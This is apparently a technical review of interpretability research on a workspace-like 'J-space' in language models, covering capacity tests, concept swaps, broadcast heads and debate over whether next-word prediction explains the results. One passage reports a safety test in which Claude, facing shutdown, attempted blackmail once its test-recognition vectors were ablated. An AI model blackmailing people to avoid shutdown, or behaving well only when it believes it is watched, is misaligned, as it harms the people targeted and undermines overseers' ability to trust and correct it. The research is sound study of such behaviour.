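Analysis with a second method, a sparse autoencoder, also showed that most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, many with a recognisable meaning. When features that simply promote the next token were excluded, at most about 15% of the dictionary was closely aligned with a few J-lens vectors. One aligned feature represented the idea of a limit and was active on phrases such as "strictly positive". Features outside the J-space mostly did bookkeeping, such as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation. Aligned features were active less often than average but more strongly, which the researchers regard as consistent with all-or-none entry.

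Neither the count of 25 nor the small share of variance establishes a bottleneck. We would expect both from sparse coding, in which a system uses only a few of its very many representations at a time. Similarly, a page of English contains a few hundred of the language's many thousands of words, but the writer could have used more. To find a bottleneck, researchers have to require the network to represent more at once and see whether the number of contents stops rising, or whether one content keeps another out.

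### Reading long lists

Gurnee and colleagues increased the demand by giving the model lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it was among the lens's top 25 in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma. This number stayed the same as the list grew, because older words dropped out as new ones arrived. In a single layer, at 79% of the model's depth, only one or two were present, so different layers can hold different words at the same position.

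Related words, by contrast, could appear in the lens before the model had read them. After the single word "shark", the lens already listed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal words filled most of the lens's list, whether or not the model had read them yet. When a list came from one category, nearly all of its 80 words had become present by the time the model had read the first few.

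The model can't have retained words it had not read. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it was representing the category, and that the lens, which can display only single tokens, shows a category as the words that belong to it. The figure of 80 also depends on combining layers. Fourteen of the measured layers fall within the workspace band, and each contributes its top 25 tokens, for a total of 350 places.

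In the same lists, a change of subject cleared earlier contents. When eight colours followed eight animals, the first colour displaced most of the animal words. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category appeared at the start of its block and disappeared within the first few words of the next. The passing of time did not clear them, since words within a block stayed present long after the model had read them.

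The method partly builds in the flat count of about six, though that count still looks more like a limit than the 25 active vectors do. The lens's top 25 always contains 25 words, so a word can drop off the list because others have overtaken it, even if its own amount in the activation has not changed. The researchers found the same contrast between related and unrelated lists at other cutoffs, but any cutoff by rank has this property. The model was also only reading, so it had no reason to keep the earlier words active at each comma. A task that required all of them, such as finding the one that comes first in the alphabet, would put more pressure on its capacity.

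### Two mental tasks at once

A test with two simultaneous tasks provides better evidence of competition. Gurnee and colleagues again had the model copy a sentence about an old painting, but this time told it to concentrate on two things. These were citrus fruits and farm animals in one version, and citrus fruits and the calculation 3² − 2 in the other.

The two concepts shared positions easily. Partway through the word "crookedly", fruit and animal words alternated on the lens's list. The concept and the sum appeared at different positions, the fruit partway through "crookedly" and the answer to the sum later, at "on".

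To measure this, the researchers took the positions where one task's content was in the lens's top ten and counted how often the other task's content was there too. They compared this with the rate expected if neither task affected the other, which they estimated from prompts that contained only one of the tasks.

| Tasks | Observed rate of sharing | Rate expected without interference |
|---|---|---|
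| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a sum | 0.09 | 0.29 |

This result is harder to attribute to the ranking method. If words were crowding each other out of the top ten, two concepts would also interfere with each other, but they hardly did. Calculating apparently leaves less room for other content than holding a concept does, at least at the same position.

The overall decline was moderate. The sum's answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials when the sum was the only task, and in 72% when the model also had to think of fruit. The rates for the other contents fell less. The model never stated the answer, so these figures measure what the lens could read and don't measure how often the model would have got the sum wrong.

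Of all the capacity measurements, this one comes closest to showing a bottleneck in the theory's sense, because the presence of one content makes another less likely. But the bottleneck is at a single position, and the model can use different positions in a sentence for different tasks. The experiment also tested only two tasks at a time. Testing three, four or five concepts would show whether there is a limit to how many fit together.

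### Comparison with human limits

Dehaene and Naccache say that human working memory holds three or four items, and that only one representation at a time can receive attention in the workspace. They at first thought the J-space's 25 vectors were too many to produce a strong bottleneck, but suspected the number was inflated because several tokens may describe one object or scene. They suggested that the set might be better understood as a single state of mind. The word lists support this, since they show one or two coherent ideas in a layer and about six across layers.

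These numbers look close to the human ones, but they come from a different kind of test. In a memory-span test, people try to hold on to the items, and an item they lose is usually gone. A transformer's attention heads can look back at what earlier layers computed at any earlier position, so a word that has left the J-space at the current position is still available. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model's workspace therefore doesn't have to hold items over time. Brains may do something similar on a small scale, storing items in temporary synaptic changes and reactivating them on cue, but much less reliably.

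Each position in the text also has its own J-space, so a limit of one or two active ideas applies only to a single position and layer. Across a page of text, the total can be hundreds of times larger.

### Selecting one object from a picture

If a workspace has limited room, the current task should influence what gets in. Huang and Wang tested this with 100 photographs. They chose three visible objects in each and wrote a question about each object that identified it by colour, position or surroundings without naming it. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B each photograph with one question at a time and applied a version of the J-lens at the last position before the answer.

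A question counted as a success if the name of the requested object ranked above the names of the other two. A photograph counted as a success only if all three questions succeeded in the same layer. A layer in which the question had no effect would score zero, because the same object would rank first every time. Random rankings would succeed for only one photograph in 27.

The success rate was close to zero in the early layers and rose sharply within the estimated workspace. When Huang and Wang replaced the photographs with plain grey images, the rate rose much less, so the model was not just guessing the object from the wording of the question. The same pattern appeared in all nine models. Larger models selected more reliably in the Qwen and Gemma families, but the largest DeepSeek model selected no better than the middle one.

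However, the requested object is also the answer the model is about to give, so its high rank may reflect preparation for output rather than entry into a workspace. One of Huang and Wang's examples avoids this problem by keeping the answer the same. The model saw a picture of a blue cup and a yellow book, and answered "cup" both to a direct question and to an instruction to ignore the book and name the other object. "Book" ranked much lower in the workspace layers after the instruction than after the direct question. In another example with the same picture, a question about the object on the left raised the rank of "blue" as well as "cup", though the question did not mention colour.

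These examples show that a question can change which contents are prominent, but not that it keeps the others out. An object can fail the ranking test and still be high on the lens's list. In a picture of a dog in the foreground and a cat beside a distant tree, a question about the background moved both "cat" and "tree" up the list. The model answered "cat", but "tree" became readable in earlier layers. To demonstrate exclusion, an experiment would have to show that the unrequested object has no effect on later processing, for example by swapping its representation for another and checking that nothing changes. Even then, the comparison with the gorilla experiment would be incomplete, because someone who missed the gorilla cannot report it afterwards, while a model still has access to the picture when it receives the next question.

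Huang and Wang also followed the cup and the book through training. They connected an existing vision network to an existing language model and trained only the link between them. The names of both objects became more readable early on, but at first "book" ranked higher whichever object the question was about. After 1,000 training steps the question began to affect the ranking, and at later stages the object asked about ranked higher. In this one example, information became readable before the model could select from it reliably. Since the language model was already fully trained, this shows how a new source of information becomes connected to selection, not how selection first develops.

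Huang and Wang describe a related result on text by Chun and colleagues (2026), who tracked an intermediate value through a calculation. The model's internal states varied clearly with the value while the model was computing it, and again when a later step used it. In between, they varied much less, although trained probes could still recover the value. Chun and colleagues interpret this as limited capacity going to whatever the model is currently computing.

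### What decides which contents get in

Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space. The model's task clearly has an influence, since the length of a line appears there when a question calls for it but not when the model is just continuing the text. But "Spanish" was present equally often in tasks that used it and tasks that did not, and mentioning a concept was often enough to bring it in.

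In the networks that Goyal and colleagues designed, selection happens at a known step, where the workspace's slots are matched with the specialists that could write to them. An ordinary transformer has no such step, but two of its general features could produce competition. Each attention head has a fixed total of attention to divide among positions, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. The model also rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, so when one content grows, the others become relatively weaker. But both features affect all the contents of the stream, so neither explains why only some information enters the J-space.

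Researchers could look for a mechanism by disabling components one at a time to find those whose loss keeps "Spanish" out of the J-space but leaves the model's other information about the language intact. They could then repeat the search for other contents. If the same few components controlled entry for many contents, the model would have something like a shared gate. If each content depended on its own components, the J-space would be a collection of separately produced representations in a common format. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish a single stream from a privileged set of representations, and only the shared gate would fit the single stream.

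## How contents reach the rest of the network, and what receives them

Even if a shared gate controlled entry to the J-space, the J-space would be a workspace only if many other processes could use its contents. A transformer seems to meet this condition by design, since every later layer reads the whole residual stream. The debate about workspaces in language models therefore began with the residual stream, before anyone had measured a J-space.

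### The residual stream as a workspace

The residual stream resembles the blackboard of early AI because every component can use it. In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues considered whether this resemblance makes the stream a workspace. They found the argument weak because the stream is wide and lacks the bottleneck that global workspace theory requires.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "bottleneck". Nanda calls the residual stream a bottleneck between layers because intermediate results must pass through it to reach later layers. In workspace theory, a bottleneck must also be narrow enough that one content can exclude another. The stream is wide, typically with thousands of dimensions, and a network can use many more directions than that as long as only a few are active at once.

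A content can also be in the stream without the model being able to use it flexibly. A model that breaks lines at the right length must have the character count somewhere in its stream, yet no numbers appear in the J-space until a question requires them. Gurnee and colleagues cite a related finding by Bogdan and Lindsey that a model stores a person's name or traits in one format while the text is about that person and in another format afterwards. The model can answer explicit questions only from the first format.

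The 2026 experiments narrowed the candidate workspace from the whole stream to the J-space, a sparse part of it that accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. Later components are connected to the J-space no more directly than to the rest of the stream, so it can be a broadcast channel only if many of them respond more to its directions than to others. Researchers can test this by changing something the J-space holds and seeing how the model's answers change, or by examining the network's weights.

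### One concept, many operations

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompts that apply different operations to the same country, such as "The capital of France is", "Most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". In every prompt, they made the same swap between the J-lens vectors for France and China, at every token position across a band of middle layers. If each operation takes its input from the J-space, each should then return the answer for China. The model did give China's capital, language and continent.

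The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four operations for each category. Each category had four items, which gives twelve ordered pairs to swap, so the sixteen operations produced 192 trials. The answer for the new item became the model's top choice in 76 of them. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number to 101.

Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and swaps of number words in none. The other 34 successes came from 96 trials with months and animals, and swaps of months succeeded more often than swaps of animals. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original item, and the answer for the new item often appeared further down its list of possible answers.

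Much of this variation depends on how strongly the original concept was present in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues measured this as the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector, which is higher the closer the two are in direction. Similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words, so with number words there was little of the original concept to swap out.

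The researchers suggest two explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small whole numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the vectors for the number tokens don't match. The earlier arithmetic experiment gives some support to the idea that the model can bypass the J-space for numbers it takes directly from the text. Swapping a calculated number changed the answer, but swapping a number given in the prompt had almost no effect.

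Timing could also explain some failures. In Nanda's account of factual recall, a model retrieves many facts about a name as soon as it processes that name. If the model retrieves an animal's properties before the layers where the swap begins, changing the animal leaves those properties in place. Starting the swap at different depths for each category would test this.

For countries, the result is good evidence that a single representation can serve several uses, but weaker evidence about the number of receivers. Capitals, languages and continents are all facts about a country, and the same components might retrieve all of them. Each prompt also requires only one operation, so the test shows that a content is available to whichever process needs it, but doesn't show that many processes receive it at once. He and Wu's purpose-built models provided stronger evidence of this, because three modules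 used the same packet in a single run. A comparable test in Claude would use one prompt that requests the capital, language and continent, and check whether a single swap, made before the model starts answering, changes all three.

Nanda also suggests that some answers may involve no look-up. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. The model could then get from France to Paris by addition, without any component that receives "France" and retrieves its capital. In his group's tests of two-step facts on Qwen, swapping the answer directly always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects that the facts were too easy and included related pairs of this kind. He thinks addition is unlikely to explain Claude's answers to two-step questions, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than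 swapping the answer. Ruling it out for the sixteen operations would require the same comparison.

### Amplification by MLP blocks

A content can travel through the layers at its own position or through attention heads to later positions, and Gurnee and colleagues also examined the weights along both routes.

For the route through the layers, they measured how strongly the next MLP block responds to a direction. They fed the block a vector *v* of length 1 and divided the size of its output by the typical size for a random direction *r*:

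gain(*v*) = |MLP(*v*)| / median |MLP(*r*)|

A gain of 1 means that the block responds to *v* as strongly as to a random direction. The gain for J-lens vectors was about 1 before the workspace layers, rose to roughly 10 within them and fell again near the end. By comparison, the directions along which individual neurons in the previous layer write their output had a gain of about 1 throughout.

A few neurons responding very strongly could make a block's output large, so they also counted how many neurons were tuned to these directions. They took six equal groups of sparse autoencoder features, ranked by how closely they aligned with a few J-lens vectors. For each neuron, they found the feature that best matched its input weights, which determine what it responds to. By chance, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. In the early workspace layers, the most aligned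 group contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the least aligned group for 6%.

The neurons' output weights, which determine what they add to the stream, showed the same preference, most strongly in the late workspace layers. Few layers remain to read contents written that late. Gurnee and colleagues think much of this late writing prepares the output, so it may have little to do with broadcast.

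Butlin, Shiller and colleagues caution that the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the network too. The lens calculation traces influence through every later block, including the next one, so it favours directions that the next block amplifies. Comparing groups of autoencoder features doesn't remove the problem, because the researchers used the J-lens to rank them. But the selection method can't be the whole explanation, because the lens is built the same way for the early layers, where the gain is only about 1. A stricter control would use directions that change the final-layer vector just as much without favouring a few particular tokens.

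A high gain also doesn't show what the block does with the content. The logit lens's directions are the same in every layer, but their cosine similarity to the J-lens vectors rises from near 0 to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% of the network's depth, so the J-lens direction for a given token changes considerably over those layers. Some of the amplification may therefore come from blocks that rewrite "France" in the next layer's format rather than use it to work something out. Researchers could tell these apart by applying the lens to the block's output. Finding "France" there would suggest that the block is passing the content on, while "Paris" or "Europe" would suggest that it is using it.

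In global workspace theory, the workspace passes contents on and the specialists use them, but in a transformer the same MLP blocks may do both.

### Attention heads that relay the J-space

A fixed matrix, *W*, determines what an attention head copies from the positions it attends to. If the head attends to a position whose stream contains the direction *v*, it adds *Wv* to the stream at the current position. Gurnee and colleagues used this matrix to score every head in the workspace layers on two measures:

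1. Gain is the average size of *Wv* over all the J-lens vectors, relative to its size for random directions. A head with high gain copies J-space contents strongly.
2. Label preservation measures whether "France" is still recognisable as "France" after copying. For each J-lens vector *v*, the researchers ranked all the J-lens vectors by how closely they matched *Wv* and took one divided by the rank of the original. If the original ranks first for two vectors and second for a third, the average is (1 + 1 + ½) / 3, or about 0.83. They compared this average with the one for random directions, so that a head that copies everything equally well scores zero.

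A head that amplified "France" but turned it into "Peru" would score well only on gain. The researchers ranked the heads on both measures, judged each head by the worse of its two ranks, and called the best 1% "broadcast heads".

Picking the best 1% of heads guarantees high scores for almost any set of directions. They therefore repeated the selection for five other sets, choosing the best heads for each. One set was the J-lens vectors rotated together, which keeps the angles between them but changes their directions in the stream. The others were the neurons' output directions and three groups of autoencoder features. The heads chosen for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those chosen for any other set. Of the three autoencoder groups, the one most aligned with the J-space came closest.

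Most of the broadcast heads are in the first half of the workspace layers. A single head can carry only a small part of the stream, and the J-lens vectors spread over fewer dimensions in these layers than in later ones, so each head can copy more of the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues tested what these heads do by setting the heads' output to zero and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

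| Measurement | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lens's top 25 words that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the predicted next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected word (0.54 normally) | 0.09 | Slightly above normal |

The heads affect the contents of the J-space much more than they affect ordinary prediction. The drop in reports is the clearest evidence that the heads carry information the model uses, because the model has to retrieve the injected word from the question when it writes its answer. The comparison with random heads shows that losing 1% of the heads is not enough to cause the failure.

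Even so, two-thirds of the lens's top words survived at the most affected layers. A position can compute many of its contents itself or receive them through other heads. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues also consider the evidence inconclusive because the scores are averages over all the J-lens vectors, so each head might carry only part of the J-space or copy its contents imperfectly. They would be more convinced by heads that carried most of the J-space accurately.

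Nanda's group repeated some of the experiments on Qwen, but not the gain and relay measurements. The injected-word test also covers only one use of relayed content, which is reporting it. Removing the broadcast heads during the test with France and China would show whether the same heads supply other operations. The country and the question would have to be at different positions in the prompt, since a model could otherwise answer without relaying the country.

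### Whether there are specialists to receive the contents

The experiments on Claude provide some evidence of processes that work largely on their own, as specialists would. The model keeps writing Spanish after a swap has changed the language named in its J-space, and it seems to do the first step of the arithmetic problem outside the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier work by the Anthropic team, in which a model could report the sum of two numbers, but its explanation of how it added them had little to do with how it had actually done so.

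These findings show that the network can do some tasks without the J-space, but they don't establish that separate parts of the network do them. Continuing a text and counting characters may use mostly the same attention heads and neurons. To demonstrate two specialists, researchers would have to find one set of components whose removal impairs language identification but not counting, and another whose removal does the reverse.

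The commentators draw different conclusions from this evidence. Dehaene and Naccache write that training produces a distinction between encapsulated modules and a workspace that the original architecture lacks. Gurnee and colleagues make a weaker claim, stating that they have no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules outside the J-space. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues suggest that a language model may instead consist of many circuits that vary widely in sophistication and in how closely they connect to one another. The weaker claim fits the experiments better. It is also what we would expect if brains tend towards isolated specialists because long connections use up resources, since standard training does not penalize long connections.

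The meaning of "global" broadcast is unclear in a network without specialists. In the standard theory, the workspace doesn't have to influence every computation directly, because each computation belongs to a specialist that receives the broadcast. For example, a visual specialist can receive the instruction to look for a face without every edge-detecting cell receiving it. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that a network without clear modules may have many circuits that neither respond to the workspace nor belong to anything that does. We could still measure how many components respond to the J-space, but we would have no complete list of receivers to compare them with.

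### Why expert routing is not workspace selection

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sounds like a set of specialists. Each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token's vector to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream. This saves computation because most experts don't run for any given token.

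The router in a mixture-of-experts model chooses which experts process a vector, but it doesn't select among the vector's contents as a workspace would. If a vector contains both "France" and "violin", the chosen experts receive both, so neither concept has excluded the other. The vector also goes to only a few experts, whereas a broadcast would reach all of them. Any broadcast happens afterwards, when the experts' outputs enter the residual stream and later layers can read them, as in an ordinary transformer.

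The experts are also not necessarily specialists in the theory's sense. Developers usually train the router to divide tokens fairly evenly among the experts, even when the text calls for some kinds of work more than others. An expert may handle a mixture of word types and topics, and one task may use different experts in every layer.

In VanRullen and Kanai's design, the current task determines which networks connect to the workspace. Routing resembles this, but the router does not translate the selected content for the other networks.

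A mixture-of-experts model could still develop a J-space. Nanda's group computed a J-lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model of this type that uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it thoroughly. Because the experts in such models are already separate, researchers could measure each expert's gain for J-lens vectors and see whether nearly all the experts respond to the J-space or only a few.

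### What each workspace claim needs

The three claims that Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish require increasingly specific evidence.

| Claim | What it requires | Evidence in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | The model can report, summon and reason with some representations, unlike most others | Strong, from swaps, injections and ablations |
| Privileged stream | These representations also share mechanisms for entering and for influencing the rest of the network | Suggestive, from signs of limited capacity, hidden steps that build on one another, and broadcast heads |
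| Workspace as the theory describes it | The stream also connects specialists and sends the same contents to all of them | Broad influence on later processing, but no identified specialists |

To explain the difference between a set and a stream, they imagine a model in which some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing. Each group has its own routes in and out, and the two hardly affect each other. The J-lens would still find both, because both can lead to words. An experiment that averaged over all the representations could make the two separate systems look like one.

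The swap test gave very different results for different categories, which is some reason to suspect that the J-space is several channels rather than a single stream. Number swaps may have failed because number words are only weakly present in the J-space, but that leaves open whether countries, months and animals reach later processes by the same route. Researchers could look for broadcast heads using only the J-lens vectors for countries, then remove those heads and test all three categories. If answers got worse by a similar amount in all three, that would support a single stream. If only answers about countries got worse, the J-space would look more like several channels with a similar format.

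The commentators agree on much of this. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues think the findings justify the name "global workspace", but are not convinced that the representations form a single stream. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has the full architecture the theory ascribes to the brain. Nanda accepts that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results but takes no strong position on whether it is a global workspace.

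### Measuring two-way access

The measurements of reading and writing in Claude are separate, so they do not rule out a set of components that receives information from many specialists and sends information to many others without passing on anything it has received. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) proposes a way to detect this, using mathematics that engineers developed to analyse how inputs drive a system and how its internal state affects its outputs.

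The method treats a candidate workspace as a small system inside the larger network. If *z* is the candidate's internal state, *u* the activity arriving from the rest of the network and *y* the candidate's effect on the rest, then

*z*(*t* + 1) = *Az*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Cz*(*t*)

The matrix *B* describes what gets in, *A* how the state changes inside, and *C* what gets out. An input that enters, spends *n* steps inside and leaves again has been multiplied by *CA*ⁿ*B*. Kanai arranges these products for different delays into one large matrix, whose singular values give the strengths of the independent routes through the candidate. Four measures summarise them:

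1. Capacity is the total strength the routes would have if the directions that receive most strongly were also the ones that send most strongly.
2. Alignment is the share of this capacity that the candidate achieves, from 0 to 1.
3. Effective dimension is roughly the number of independent routes. If *p*ᵢ is route *i*'s share of the total strength, it equals exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ), which is 1 for a single route and 4 for four equal ones.
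4. Routed breadth measures how evenly the traffic is spread over all pairs of sending and receiving specialists, with a maximum of 1.

Alignment measures whether a candidate passes on what it receives, which separate measures of receiving and sending can miss. Suppose a candidate's state has two numbers, and the rest of the network can change only the first but responds only to the second. If nothing inside the candidate connects the two numbers, it receives and sends but passes nothing on, so its alignment is 0. If the rest of the network both changes and responds to the first number, alignment is 1, even though there is only one route through the candidate.

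Kanai tested the measures on a simulated network of 64 nodes. It contained four specialists of twelve nodes each, a four-node workspace, and several groups of nodes that had some features of a workspace.

| Group of four nodes | Capacity | Alignment | Effective dimension | Routed breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 3.70 | 0.98 | 3.84 | 0.93 |
| Highly connected hub | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
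| Two receivers and two senders | 2.78 | 0.15 | 2.96 | 0.83 |
| One random node from each specialist | 0.77 | 0.87 | 3.73 | 0.18 |

Each of the other groups fails on at least one measure. The hub reaches every specialist but can carry only one kind of signal, and the receivers and senders have little connecting them. A score that combined the four measures ranked the real workspace first among all 635,376 possible groups of four nodes. A faster search found exactly the right four nodes in 45 of 50 further networks. Kanai designed these networks to contain a workspace, so the results show that the method can find one but don't show whether brains or language models have one.

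Strength alone is a poor guide, as recordings from four macaques show. For candidates made of four recording channels, the total strength of the routes was roughly twice as high under deep anaesthesia as during wakefulness, while alignment was about 9% lower. Activity under anaesthesia was slower and more predictable, which strengthened the measured interactions without making them better organised. Similarly, a tenfold gain in Claude's MLP blocks shows that they respond strongly to the J-space, but it does not show that the J-space passes on what earlier components wrote there.

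Kanai did not apply the method to transformers, but Gurnee and colleagues' measurements cover parts of it. The neurons' output weights indicate what can enter the J-space, and their input weights and the MLP gain indicate what can respond to it. The preference for reading from the J-space peaks in the early workspace layers, while the preference for writing to it peaks in the late ones, so alignment is worth checking. Individual swaps suggest there is some. For example, when the model works out "spider" from a description of webs, some components write that concept and others use it to find the number of legs.

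To measure alignment more generally, researchers would need to treat successive layers as time steps and follow many small changes from earlier components, through the J-space, to later ones. They can make these changes directly in a language model, whereas Kanai had to estimate the interactions in the macaques from recordings. They would have to repeat the measurement in many contexts, because a transformer is nonlinear and its routes can change with the text. They would also have to adapt the method to a single forward pass, in which components that write to the J-space early can't receive anything back from it.

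Routed breadth would be the hardest measure to obtain, because it requires a list of specialists. Researchers could group attention heads and neurons by the tasks they affect, by the features they respond to or by layer, and calculate the breadth for each grouping. If breadth stayed high under every grouping, they could call the broadcast global without first deciding what the specialists are.

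## Whether next-word prediction alone explains the findings

Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space with a lens that selects directions by their effect on the words a model produces. Language models learn mainly by predicting words, so the lens might find such directions, and changing them might have large effects, even in a model without a workspace.

### The case for a simpler explanation

The argument has three steps:

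1. A network that predicts text has to make particular words more likely, including words it will need only several sentences later. Its activations must therefore contain directions that promote future words.
2. The J-lens averages effects on present and later words, so it will find those directions.
3. Changing a direction that strongly promotes words will change the model's reports and answers. The results of swaps and ablations therefore follow from how the lens works, and are not evidence of a workspace.

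Gurnee and colleagues write that some relationship between the J-lens's readings and verbal report is to be expected "by construction". *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, also calls that relationship unsurprising by itself. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the wide influence of J-lens vectors inside the network. But they don't consider the findings trivial, because the lens's definition gave no reason to expect the same vectors to also respond to instructions and carry hidden steps of reasoning.

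The J-lens calculation gives a vector for every token in any network that outputs scores over a vocabulary, even one with random weights, so the existence of these vectors is not evidence of a workspace. The evidence has to come from how trained models use them.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) works out which directions the lens favours and calls them coherent features. Roughly, these are directions along which a small change grows strongly on its way through the network and has a consistent effect. Consistency matters because the lens averages effects across contexts. Suppose a small change along one direction moves the final vector by one unit in each of 100 contexts. If it always moves the vector the same way, the average effect is also one unit. If it moves the vector in unrelated ways, the effects mostly cancel and the average is only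 about a tenth of a unit.

According to Ostrow and colleagues, this preference explains earlier results with the lens. They found that the lens identifies coherent features in open models better than standard alternatives do. When they made a task's features more or less coherent, the lens's response changed as the theory predicted. They take no position on whether coherent features belong to a workspace. We would expect a shared format to produce coherent features, because many processes would use each content in a similar way. But a routine that always affected the output in the same way would also be coherent, even if only one process used it.

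### What the controls exclude

The first two steps of the argument are largely correct, so the disagreement is about the third. Several controls in the Claude experiments test whether something more ordinary than a workspace could explain the effects.

| Ordinary explanation | Control | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Any direction that represents the concept would do the same | Comparing the J-space part of a concept with the remainder, then holding the J-space contents fixed | Holding the contents fixed also keeps the original concept in place |
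| Concepts found with the lens favour the J-space | Building the concept's representation from average activations | Dividing it into two parts still requires the lens |
| The vector for a hidden step already contains the answer | Comparing the depths at which swaps of the step and of the answer take effect | The comparison covers two-step facts, not every task |
| Any disturbance of the same size would have the effect | Random directions and rotated J-lens vectors | Neither promotes particular words as J-lens vectors do |
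| The sharp switch between two blended countries comes from the lens | Measuring the whole activation without the lens | The J-space may not cause the switch |
| The lens merely predicts the next token | Comparing its predictions with those of other lenses | The lens may still find directions for later words |

Random directions are a weak control for this objection because they hardly favour any particular word. The tuned lens is a better comparison because it predicts the model's next token better than the other lenses at every depth, while the J-lens predicts it worst for most of the network. On all three Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues tested, swaps along J-lens directions changed the answer to the expected one substantially more often than swaps along tuned-lens directions. If swaps worked because their directions matched the coming output, the tuned lens's directions should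 have worked at least as well.

This comparison rules out alignment with the next word as the explanation, but not alignment with later words, which the tuned lens doesn't account for. The tuned lens is also a weak comparison in the early layers, where its better predictions come almost entirely from a constant that doesn't depend on the input. A stricter control would use directions that promote later words just as strongly but don't represent the concept in question.

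### Results that word promotion explains well or badly

Nanda looked for findings that he couldn't explain unless the model stores intermediate results. One of the most convincing, in his view, came from a simple choice between A and B. The model read a history of choices ending in A, along with a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with a single letter.

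At the prompt's final full stop, the lens listed "repeat" and "continuation" after a happy outcome, and "switch" and "change" after a sad one. The prompt mentioned both strategies, so copying its words would not explain this difference. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the two strategies in the J-space, the answer changed from A to B after a happy outcome and from B to A after a sad one.

The model wasn't going to write "switch" next, and the word has no fixed connection with the letter B. To get from "switch" to B, the model has to combine the strategy with its previous choice. A stricter test would include histories that end in B, where the same exchange should change the answers in the opposite direction.

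An experiment in Chinese is easier to explain as word promotion. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", and the lens also listed the English word. Replacing the vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". If the vectors for a word in two languages overlap considerably, as Nanda expects, the swap may have promoted the Chinese word directly. The model might instead work out the answer in an English-like format and then translate it.

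Word promotion could also plausibly explain some results from longer answers. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. While the model was reading, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the vectors for these and similar words, the model's written reasoning called the situation a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

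Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognizing the test had kept the model from attempting blackmail in some runs. Nanda objects that the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing words like "test", which could then have changed the rest of its reasoning. Nanda still expects some real effect, because in the normal runs the model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. Experiments with single-word or single-letter answers largely avoid this problem because the model has no earlier text of its own to follow.

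### Working memory as a simpler reading

Nanda offers a simpler account, in which the J-space approximates the model's working memory. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2 in one forward pass, for example, a model has to work out 7 and store it in the residual stream for later layers. Nanda expects each concept that many circuits use to have one direction shared by those circuits, because a common format is efficient.

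This account explains why the model has hidden intermediate results and why several operations can use them. It doesn't require the contents to compete, the capacity to be small or the representations to form a single stream. Those properties would need separate evidence, such as the interference between a sum and a concept in Claude. Nanda finds most of the evidence for such properties plausible, but suspects that some of it has other explanations or won't hold in other models.

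### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia tested several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. For tests with a known hidden concept, they measured how high the lens ranked that concept and how much swapping it for another raised the probability of the new answer. They also swapped the answer itself, to see whether swapping the hidden concept did anything more.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
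|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Bringing a concept to mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Finding blocks of similar layers | Less distinct blocks, with a middle region made of two or three overlapping bands |
| Questions in other languages | Successful for both reading and swaps |
| Spelling mistakes | Successful |
| Concepts that a text suggests but doesn't name | Low scores, though related words ranked much higher |
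| Two-step facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda counts the low scores on suggested concepts as a success, because the test accepted only one word for each text. He considers the core claims replicated despite the failures on rhymes and arithmetic.

The result for two-step facts matters most for the objection. Swapping the hidden step had an advantage in Claude's earlier layers but not in Qwen, so the hidden step's vector may have worked through its similarity to the answer. This could be tested with harder facts whose hidden step has little direct connection to the answer.

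### Other open models

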